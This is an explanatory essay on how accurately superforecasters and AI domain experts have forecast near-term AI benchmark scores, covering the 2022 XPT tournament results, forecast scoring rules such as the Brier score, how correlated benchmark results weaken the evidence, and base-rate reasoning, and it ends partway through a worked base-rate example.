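# Superforecasters and AI researchers as forecasters of near-term AI benchmark scores

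## Who the forecasters are, what they predict and how they are scored

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and to track progress from year to year. The state of the art is the best score published on a benchmark at a given time. Since 2021 the organisers of forecasting tournaments, surveys and online platforms have asked people to predict the state of the art on a named benchmark at a stated date, usually one or two years ahead. Most of the interest has been in generalists known for accurate forecasts on other subjects and in people who know the field of AI.

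AI benchmark scores are a narrow target, but forecasts of them can prove plainly wrong within a year or two, which is rare for claims about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) present the first results of LEAP, a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. They suggest that when forecasters disagree about the long run, policymakers might rely on whoever proves most accurate in the short run. Doing so requires knowing who the forecasters are and what counts as accurate.

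### Superforecasters

The term superforecaster dates from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes how five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions, most of them geopolitical, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of online volunteers for it. Each year they picked the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, called them superforecasters and had them work together the following year.

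Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the selection rule in more detail. A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. Selection depended only on a forecaster's rank at the end of the season, which was based on accuracy for those who stated probabilities and on earnings for those who traded in a prediction market. The number of questions matters because anyone can get three or four right by luck, but luck mostly evens out over 100.

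Good Judgment Inc., which holds the trademark on "superforecaster", now also recruits superforecasters from the best performers on its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Murphy and colleagues note that most superforecasters still come from the original tournament. Some writers use the word loosely for any good forecaster.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the top 2% of forecasters kept their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the next season. According to Kokotajlo, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all the project's forecasters the correlation between one year's performance and the next year's was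 0.65 (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one).

Superforecasters' sustained accuracy may come partly from their working conditions. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Superforecasters*, noted that members of the elite teams shared news and questioned their teammates more than other participants did. Teams in general were 23% more accurate than individuals, according to a figure Kokotajlo quotes. The project also randomly assigned participants to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, which raised accuracy in all four years. A superforecaster who fills in an AI survey alone may keep the training and the habits but no longer has teammates to share news with or question.

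The bigger doubt is whether skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI benchmarks. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that questions in the IARPA tournament covered periods of a few weeks to several months. They were mainly about politics and conflict. Benchmark questions usually cover longer periods and concern a number that changes as a technology develops. Kokotajlo thinks forecasting skill is fairly general, because people who did well on some geopolitical questions tended to do well on quite different ones. It is reasonable to guess that the skill extends to benchmark scores too, but the tournament did not test this.

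### Experts, and which kind

These studies select experts and skilled forecasters in different ways. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that experts can be identified from their résumés, but skilled forecasters only from scored forecasts. They treat the relation between expertise and forecasting skill as an open empirical question. Murphy and colleagues report that most surveys of AI experts before LEAP selected people who had published at a leading machine-learning or computer-science conference. The people in those samples were AI researchers in the ordinary sense that they build or study machine-learning systems.

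Other panels drew on a wider range of experts. Only 76 of the 339 experts in LEAP were computer scientists, and the rest came from AI companies, economics and policy work. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) had 169 participants, made up of domain experts and superforecasters, and covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some of its experts might therefore have known very little about neural networks.

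"Domain expert" is thus the broader term and covers anyone the organisers recruited for knowledge of the field. An economist who studies automation and an engineer who trains language models can both sit on an AI panel as domain experts, though only the engineer is likely to have seen test results before publication. Readers therefore can't attribute a panel's performance to AI researchers unless the organisers report the researchers' results separately.

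The label "expert" can also mislead. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models forecast, uses "expert forecasters" to mean superforecasters, who are experts at forecasting but not necessarily in the subject.

### One benchmark question, taken apart

At the end of 2024, respondents to an online survey predicted the best performance that would be achieved on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the question's terms, which specify many details that the short question leaves out.

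The test consists of 500 software problems from real Python projects. An AI system receives the code and a description of the fault, and must edit the code to pass a set of automatic checks. Human software developers had already reviewed the problems to remove faulty ones. The best score to date, which was the forecasters' starting point, rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024, while the survey was open.

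During the same weeks, OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a reported score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues excluded that score because o3 had made five attempts at each problem and kept the best. They accept only single attempts, since a working engineer does not normally see the tests that will decide whether a fix is correct. Excluding o3's score lowered the baseline by almost ten percentage points. By May 2025, the best single-attempt score was 70%.

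Cost can also matter. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the organisers listed o3 at 24% but marked the figure as unconfirmed, because they could only estimate what the model had cost to run compared with human mathematicians. The best score before o3 was 2%, so two people who answered the same question three weeks apart could have known of very different top scores. A fair comparison has to take the date of each forecast into account.

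Sometimes the stated starting score is wrong. The organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, was 35%. They learned only later that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. On OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, the starting score was 24.5%. But the test has four formats for what the system sees, each with its own leaderboard, so a rule is also needed to decide which score counts as the best.

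Finally, someone has to determine the correct answer to each question, a step that forecasters call resolution. In the 2024 survey, the organisers do this themselves after the deadline. In LEAP, the institute's staff use outside data for some questions and the panel's own later answers for others, under criteria that panelists see before they forecast. Some questions cannot be scored even when the rules are set in advance. The 2024 survey asked about risk ratings that OpenAI gave its models, but in April 2025 OpenAI changed its rating system and stopped tracking persuasion as a category. Binksmith and colleagues then announced that the persuasion question would resolve as "ambiguous", so nobody gets a score for it.

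### Scoring a forecast

The two main ways to forecast a benchmark score are to state the probability that it will pass some threshold and to give a range of likely scores. For FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues asked for a range, given as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the best accuracy. A forecaster whose 25th percentile is 40% thinks there is a one in four chance that the best accuracy will be 40% or lower.

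Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Measuring this takes many questions, because a single event either happens or doesn't. Forecasters also need discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 30% of all benchmark thresholds are reached on time, someone who answers "30%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which benchmarks will reach their thresholds.

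The Brier score takes in both. Karger and colleagues define it as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and an uninformed 50% always earns 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. If the forecaster's real belief is *p*, then the score to expect from stating *f* is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

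Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster states, and it vanishes when *f* equals *p*. Shading an answer up or down therefore makes the expected score worse. (A warning about units: Atanasov and Himmelstein use an older version that is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. Kokotajlo's figures are on that scale too, so that his example of a person who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, where the formula above gives 0.16.)

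The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain of the right answer and negative otherwise, and scores nearer zero are better. It differs most from the Brier score when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If two people gave 5% and 1% to something that then happened, their Brier scores would be close, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their log scores would be −3.00 and −4.61 (using natural logarithms). A forecaster who had said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity.

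Forecasts in the form of a range are usually summarized by the 80% interval, which runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to the 90th and should contain the answer four times in five. Forecasts can also be checked by finding the percentile at which the outcome fell. If someone's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for a score are 40, 55 and 70, and the best system reaches 72, the outcome lies above the 90th percentile. This should happen to a calibrated forecaster on one question in ten, so a single case is no cause for concern, but if it keeps happening, the forecasts are too low or too narrow. LEAP's interval from the 25th to the 75th percentile is narrower and should miss half the time, so a single miss there is weak evidence of poor calibration.

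Comparing groups requires combining each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, the middle forecast when they are sorted. If five people say 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 90%, the median is 10%, while the average is 28% because of one person. Murphy and colleagues, who review the literature on combining forecasts, conclude that the simple median does quite well against more elaborate methods. A combined forecast is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts because their errors partly cancel, but errors that everyone shares do not. If all the members of a group look at the same leaderboard and underrate the next model, their median will be too low, however many of them there are.

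### Why the higher forecast can win without knowing more

Suppose forecaster A gives a 10% chance that a benchmark score will pass some threshold, and forecaster B gives 25%. If it passes, A's Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and B's is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Lower is better, so B does better by 0.2475. If it does not pass, A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.0625, so A does better by 0.0525. Over many such questions, B has the better average score if more than 17.5% (the midpoint between the two forecasts) of the thresholds are passed.

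Suppose each of them gives the same answer to ten questions, each about a different benchmark. A third forecaster, C, always tells fast benchmarks from slow ones but gives them only slightly different probabilities. C gives 15% to every threshold that will be reached and 5% to every one that won't.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score if 1 of 10 thresholds falls | Average Brier score if 4 of 10 fall |
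|---|---|---|
| A: 10% on every question | 0.0900 | 0.3300 |
| B: 25% on every question | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |
| C: 15% on those that fall, 5% on the rest | 0.0745 | 0.2905 |

C scores best and B worst in the slow year, but B beats C in the fast year, even though B made no distinction between the ten benchmarks and C sorted them perfectly. A person who answered 50% throughout would have scored 0.25 in the fast year, better than all three. When outcomes run high, people who forecast higher get better scores, whether or not they can tell the benchmarks apart. Comparing each forecaster with the group's average score, a common adjustment for question difficulty that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, doesn't fix this, because B still gets a better mark than A on each threshold that is reached.

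The problem is likely to be worse with real benchmarks, because their scores tend to rise together. The announcement of o3, for example, included high reported scores in both coding and mathematics. If scores pass ten thresholds in one year, two or three new models may be responsible, in which case the results provide much less evidence than ten separate tests of judgement would. A group that expected faster AI progress in general would win in such a year, whether or not its members understood the particular benchmarks. Testing that understanding requires a set of questions in which some scores rise quickly and others stall, and a check of whether the forecasters predicted which would do which.

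There are three views on how best to forecast near-term AI benchmark scores. The domain-knowledge view is that people who work on machine learning do best because they understand what current systems can do and what is about to change. The general-skill view is that proven forecasters do best because careful habits, such as starting from the base rate (how often comparable things have happened before), carry over to any subject. The trend view is that extrapolating the measured past rate of change works better than either group's judgement.

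## The case for domain knowledge

The best evidence for the domain-knowledge view comes from the XPT, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters answered the same benchmark questions in the same months and for the same prizes. The institute later compared their forecasts with the results on four AI benchmarks. On all four, the experts had assigned a higher probability to the actual result than the superforecasters had.

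### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar, in a post that she wrote with the institute, gives the two totals the other way round. But a table in the same post lists answers from 88 superforecasters to a question about AI catastrophe, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.)

The experts were spread across all the tournament's subjects, and only about 30 were experts on AI. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements after a group discussion. These details come from a footnote in the tournament's full report. A reader copied the footnote into the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

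According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the four-stage tournament first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. By the time the fourth stage ended and forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters had had a chance to ask experts what they knew.

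The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They also rewarded good written explanations. For questions about later dates, some as distant as 2100, they paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because the answers would come too late to score. Benchmark scores for 2024 were covered by the accuracy prizes, so participants had a reason to forecast them carefully and honestly.

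The tournament asked for forecasts of benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, as Jacob Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI forecasting two years in*. Three of the four AI results scored so far are benchmark scores for 2024, and the fourth, from a mathematics competition, dates from July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says the 38 questions it has scored "resolved by mid-2025", which is the cut-off for the whole set.

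If the benchmark questions ran to the end of 2024, they covered the 26 months after forecasting closed. The competition result came nearly 33 months after the close. Both periods exceed two years, so the XPT tests forecasting over a slightly longer range than most benchmark questions require.

### What each group expected

The first test, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, which the system has to answer without a list of options. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level, in subjects from law to physics. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts that the system has to read first. The fourth test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. For the Olympiad, the forecasters predicted the year an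 AI would win a gold medal, and AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to these outcomes. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
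| Olympiad gold level | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The institute does not explain in its summary how it reduced each group's forecasts to one probability. The natural reading is the chance that the best score would be at least as high as it turned out to be, since almost nobody would give a noticeable chance to an exact score such as 86.4%.

On that reading, the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, all inside their 80% interval. For the superforecasters, the same results fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles, so the MATH and MMLU results were above their 80% interval. The experts' forecasts were somewhat low, but the superforecasters had given MATH and MMLU scores that high less than a 10% chance. This is a better argument for the experts than the fact that their forecasts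 were higher.

Both groups put most of their probability on less progress than occurred, even on QuALITY, and the headline of Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) ended "They were all wrong." Three results above the experts' median are weak evidence that they forecast badly, because the results are related and a calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half the time. The experts' Olympiad forecast is stronger evidence against them. They gave about one chance in 12 to an AI reaching gold level as soon as one did, and the superforecasters gave about one in 43.

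A discrepancy complicates the experts' good showing on MATH. Steinhardt, who had access to the two groups' forecast distributions for 2024, gives the experts' median for MATH as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%. On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, Barnett's (2021) question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* resolved at 94.8%. If the institute had used that score, the experts' probability of a result at least that high should have been about 5%, well below the reported 21.4%.

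On a straight line between the experts' 50th and 95th percentiles, a 21.4% chance corresponds to a score of about 89.5%. So the institute may have accepted a lower score than Metaculus did, under different rules. The choice of rules can make that much difference. In the summer of 2023, the record on MATH was 69.6% for systems working without running code and 84.3% for systems allowed to run it. Alternatively, the institute may have averaged the individual experts' probabilities, and a few experts with very wide ranges could have pulled the average up. If 94.8% is the right score, the result was at the very edge of the experts' range, and their calibration on MATH looks much worse.

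The size of the "surprise" on QuALITY also clearly depends partly on the choice of score. A Metaculus question by elifland (2022), *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, used only the harder questions and a marking scheme that deducts points for wrong answers. It resolved at 69.7, while the crowd had forecast 80.6. The crowd was therefore too optimistic, whereas the XPT's participants, who forecast QuALITY scores on a different scale, had been too pessimistic.

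### What the experts might have known

Steinhardt, who teaches at Berkeley, compared the two groups in August 2023. The 2024 scores were not yet available, so he used the latest Metaculus forecasts instead, reasoning that the Metaculus crowd had an extra year of information and had done well the year before. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. A score should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile only about 5% of the time, so both groups' forecasts looked too low, the superforecasters' more so.

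He ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters and concluded that they had done "pretty well", though their ranges were probably too narrow. His ranking was provisional because it compared one group of forecasts with another, but the institute's later figures match it.

The simplest explanation for the experts' better forecasts is that they followed the news. In July 2022, while participants were submitting their first forecasts, Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' first-stage forecast for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, only five points above Minerva's score. The experts' first-stage forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suggests that this may simply be because they had heard about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters may have run short of time in the first stage.

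Knowing about a recent result is an advantage, but that knowledge is easy to share. By the final stage, at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's figures for MATH (50.3% achieved, 12.7% predicted) as a warning against underestimating progress. Forecasters in either group could therefore have known about Minerva by then. If the institute's figures come from that stage, as seems likely, the remaining gap must have had another source.

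A better candidate is an understanding of how scores go up. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast illustrates this because he wrote down his reasoning. He listed ways someone might improve on Minerva by June 2023 and guessed how much each would add. For example, training on more mathematics might add about 5 percentage points, and getting the model to write better intermediate steps another 3 to 5. Altogether, he found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points.

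The record rose by 18 points, to 69.6%, when researchers adapted GPT-4 to mathematics. Steinhardt estimates that 8 of those points came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions. He attributes 5 to GPT-4's greater size, 4 to a better balance between size and training data, and 2 to more data. He subtracts 1 because GPT-4 had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. He had thought of most of these factors but had forgotten that new models usually train on more data as well as being larger. The 69.6% result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark.

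Someone outside the field would have struggled to write that list. A generalist looking at the jump from 7% to 50% could reasonably have thought that the easy improvements had all been made, whereas Steinhardt could name several that nobody had tried. If the XPT experts reasoned similarly, they had grounds for higher forecasts that did not depend on general enthusiasm about AI.

Two forecasts by one person are weak evidence, though, as Steinhardt says. People who volunteer to publish their forecasts, as he did, are also likely to be better forecasters than average. A bigger problem for the domain-knowledge view is that he judged the Metaculus crowd to have done slightly better than he did on the same two questions. The crowd probably included people who worked on AI, but Metaculus doesn't require any expertise, and its users reached a similar forecast without needing his list of improvements.

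Some people in the field had a more direct advantage. One XPT participant commented under Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Their forecast would have been excellent, but it would not have been evidence of good judgement. The MMLU figures therefore exclude at least one very well-informed forecaster, and we can't tell from the scores whether everyone else with inside knowledge also skipped the question.

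### Four questions or one?

The experts came out ahead on all four tests. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the four results are independent.

A standard way to weigh such evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other gave to it. A ratio of 3 means that the result should triple the odds that the first forecaster has the better picture of the world. If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply:

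2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

So someone who began with no opinion about which group's forecasts to trust would end up favouring the experts' by about 65 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

The joint probabilities give the same number. If the questions are independent, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four scores would get as far as they did, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 1 in 32,000. Independence is doubtful, though, because benchmark scores tend to rise together, and few AI experts in 2022 would have put the chance of strong progress on all four tests as low as 1 in 500.

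At the opposite extreme, suppose that a single cause, such as a new generation of much better language models, drove all four results, so that the least expected of them could not happen without the other three. The chance of all four is then the chance of the least expected one, the Olympiad gold. The experts gave that 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. If the institute had asked only one of the other questions, the ratio would have been between 2.2 and 3.5. So with one shared cause, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, and someone who began undecided should be roughly 70% to 80% confident in the experts' forecasts.

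The true ratio must be somewhere in between, probably nearer the low end. In June 2023 the records on MATH and MMLU both depended on GPT-4. The Olympiad is a mathematics contest, and a system that improves at one kind of contest problem is likely to improve at others. QuALITY is the most distinct of the four because it measures reading, but language models took that test too. If the four questions were worth about two independent ones, the ratio would be about 8 to 1, which would be respectable evidence but much weaker than 65 to 1.

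(The same correction helps the superforecasters in another way. Four results in a row above a group's expectations look like a persistent bias if they are independent, but if they share a cause, the group may have made one mistake and paid for it four times.)

We can also use the four pairs of figures to check roughly whether the experts could tell the tests apart or just expected more of AI in general. We can start by converting the superforecasters' probabilities to odds, multiplying them all by about 3.4, and converting them back.

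| Test | Superforecasters, odds × 3.4 | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 26% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 21% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 46% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level | 7% | 8.6% |

Applying the same adjustment to the superforecasters' forecast for every test brings each one within five points of the experts' forecast. Both groups found the QuALITY result least surprising and the Olympiad gold most surprising, and they differed mainly in how fast they expected AI to progress overall. There were only four questions, and all four results were higher than expected, so this can't rule out that the experts had more detailed knowledge. But there is hardly any sign of it in the forecasts, and an outsider who was just more bullish about AI could have made very similar forecasts.

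The experts also gave higher forecasts on other AI questions. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For spending on AI training in 2024, the experts' median was $60 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million. Epoch estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023, more than the superforecasters predicted for 2024.

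The experts' forecasts implied that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, and the superforecasters' forecasts implied a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Both groups were below Epoch's own range of 2.2 to 5.6, though the experts were slightly closer. The gap between the groups was wider on a question that is still open, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

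The experts' uniformly higher forecasts could reasonably reflect knowledge of the field. If AI was about to advance quickly, people who understood it should have had higher forecasts for everything connected with it. But the shift could also have had other causes. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the full report that another reader quotes under the institute's announcement. Many people in that movement worry about advanced AI and expect it to arrive soon. Experts who came to the subject through such worries might have forecast rapid progress before they learned anything about MATH or MMLU.

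Climate technology is a useful comparison, because there too the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, both in making green hydrogen cheaper and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. It may be that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, in which case the AI experts had the luck to be working on one that delivered. (Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.)

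### Were the experts AI researchers?

The XPT's AI experts were domain experts in the broad sense, and it's unclear how many of them built or studied machine-learning systems. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes the tournament's experts as typically coming from academic departments, research labs and think tanks. Someone who had never trained a model could qualify through publications on the dangers of AI.

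Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in a passage reproduced in *The Extinction Tournament* that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" and that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He adds that he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he could have missed the researchers. His account also suggests that the two groups' knowledge overlapped, since some of the superforecasters knew a good deal about AI.

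The experts who remained may not be typical of those who signed up. A commenter on the institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. These rates cover all subjects, and AI experts may have dropped out less often than the others. But when half of a group leaves, those who stay are likely to be unusually interested in forecasting or in the risks under discussion. The organisers also caution that the people who signed up were not a representative sample of experts in their fields.

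The institute's summary gives a single figure per question for domain experts and does not separate the AI researchers from the others. Later writers have sometimes described these experts as AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for instance, credits "machine learning researchers" with improved calibration and cites only Steinhardt, whose evidence on this point was his own two forecasts and those of the XPT's AI experts.

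If most of the 30 or so AI experts came from policy and risk research, then fairly modest knowledge of the field was enough to beat the superforecasters on these questions, and working researchers might have done better still. But the researchers might instead have given lower forecasts than the experts whose main concern was the danger of advanced AI. Separate medians for the two kinds of expert, even with only a dozen people in each group, would show which is closer to the truth.

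## The case for general forecasting skill and base-rate caution

AI questions made up only a small part of the XPT. The tournament had 172 questions, and the 38 that now have answers cover AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

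The tie between superforecasters and experts is the best evidence for the general-skill view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the superforecasters with experts who were answering questions in their own fields, so nuclear specialists' guesses about language models did not lower the experts' scores. The superforecasters had no special field and still did about as well, though they may have learned something from the experts during the joint debates.

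Older evidence also suggests a tie between generalists and experts more than a win for generalists. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the Good Judgment Project showed that ordinary people could forecast as accurately as experts in some domains, or maybe more accurately. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* is more cautious. It reports that some people forecast much better than most, but finds it unclear whether they outperform experts, and notes a lack of data.

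### How large the gaps were

The institute uses standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread, to report differences in accuracy. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations. A randomly chosen member of the more accurate group would have a better score than a randomly chosen member of the other about 55 times in 100. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it, but 38 questions, some of them related, may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

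A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile. If scores were equally spread in both groups, a random participant would beat a random member of this sample about 90 times in 100. Choosing either superforecasters or experts over educated laypeople therefore mattered a lot, though it mattered little which of the two was chosen. The public sample lacked both the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' track record, so the gap doesn't show which of these helped more.

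The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Someone with access to a panel of superforecasters or AI researchers would therefore gain much more by using the panel's median than by switching from an individual in one group to an individual in the other.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a no-change forecast, which assumes that the present value will still hold at the resolution date. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. This supports starting from the status quo, but it also makes the overall tie less impressive, because questions about unlikely events reward everyone who gives a low number and hardly test who understands the subject. For example, if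 one person gives 2% and another gives 5% to a nuclear incident that never happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.0004 and 0.0025.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The climate questions tested the two groups harder, because both expected a good deal of change. One asked about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and another about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. These were the median forecasts for 2024 and the outcomes:

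| Quantity | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ removed by direct air capture, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were $3 too low on hydrogen and the experts $4 too low. On air capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the outcome and the experts' was 60 times. In both cases the superforecasters expected less progress and were closer, but their air capture forecast was still far too high to be called cautious.

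The hydrogen result depends somewhat on whose costs we use. *BNEF Forecasts Sharper Green H2 Price Drop By 2050* (2024) reports a range of $3.74 to $11.70 per kilogram at the end of 2024, from the energy analysts BloombergNEF. The superforecasters' median is closer than the experts' to any cost above $4, so the experts would be closer only for the cheapest projects. The climate tracker Speed & Scale, also citing BloombergNEF, gives an average of $6.87 for 2025.

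Professional energy analysts have also been too optimistic. BloombergNEF more than tripled its estimate of hydrogen's cost in 2050, citing the price of electrolysers, the machines that split water. It now expects $1.60 to $5.09, a 2050 range that includes both XPT medians for 2024. The International Energy Agency also raised its cost estimates in 2024, according to Argus Media's *IEA raises 2030 renewable H2 cost estimates*. An expert who followed the field's projections would have adopted its optimism along with its knowledge, so an outsider who distrusted them would have forecast more accurately.

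The AI experts may have had the same tendency. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that they generally gave somewhat earlier dates than other participants for AI reaching certain capabilities, and higher odds of large long-term effects, such as very fast economic growth. If experts in every field tend to expect change, that would explain why the XPT's experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology.

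The forecasts on the 2030 benchmark questions don't fit this explanation well. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the organisers as saying that there was "little or no separation between the groups" on those questions, but a general lean towards change should have shown up there too. The lean may have been hidden if both groups expected scores close to the maximum by 2030, which would leave the experts little room to go higher.

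### Whether hydrogen should count in an AI question

One fair objection is that hydrogen forecasts are irrelevant to questions about AI benchmarks. Knowing about electrolysers doesn't help anyone forecast MATH scores, and the people who misjudged hydrogen were probably not the people who forecast MATH. Experts and superforecasters could also be equally accurate on average across all subjects even if experts do better on AI and worse elsewhere. In that case, the AI record is the one to use.

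This reply would deserve most of the weight if the AI record were longer, but with only four related results, the record across all subjects still matters. The groups tied overall, which justifies starting undecided between them. The AI results then favour the experts by the odds calculated earlier, between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1. The climate results don't change those odds, but they make the reason for them less certain, because a tendency to predict change would have produced the same AI scores as real insight. Telling the two apart would require AI questions on which progress was slower than expected, where experts with real insight should sometimes have given lower forecasts than the superforecasters.

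### A base rate, worked through

Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark is below 10%, and the question is whether it will reach 50% within about a year. A forecaster who starts from base rates first collects similar past cases, known as a reference class, and counts how often the event happened. The forecaster then allows for the small number of cases. One standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, turns *h* hits in *n* cases into a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so one hit in two cases gives 50% and no hits in two gives 25% instead of zero. Finally, the forecaster adjusts for whatever is special about the benchmark.

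Base-rate forecasting is easy when everyone agrees on the reference class. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, both XPT groups forecast the number of health emergencies the World Health Organization would declare mostly by counting past declarations and projecting them forward. Benchmarks have no such obvious list of past events to count, as four histories show.

The first case is Minerva's jump on MATH. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, Epoch AI lists 35% for a model from July 2023 and 60% for one from September 2024. Humanity's Last Exam, which covers subjects from chemistry to law, came out in early 2025 with a best score of 13.4%, and the newsletter Understanding AI later put the leading model, Google's Gemini 3.1, at 44.7%. In the slowest case, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Those figures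 match the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Benchmark | Start | Later score | 50% within about a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% (2021) | 50.3% (mid-2022) | Yes, just |
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (July 2023) | 60% (September 2024) | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (early 2026) | No |
| ARC-AGI, first version | 0% (2020) | 5% (2024) | No |

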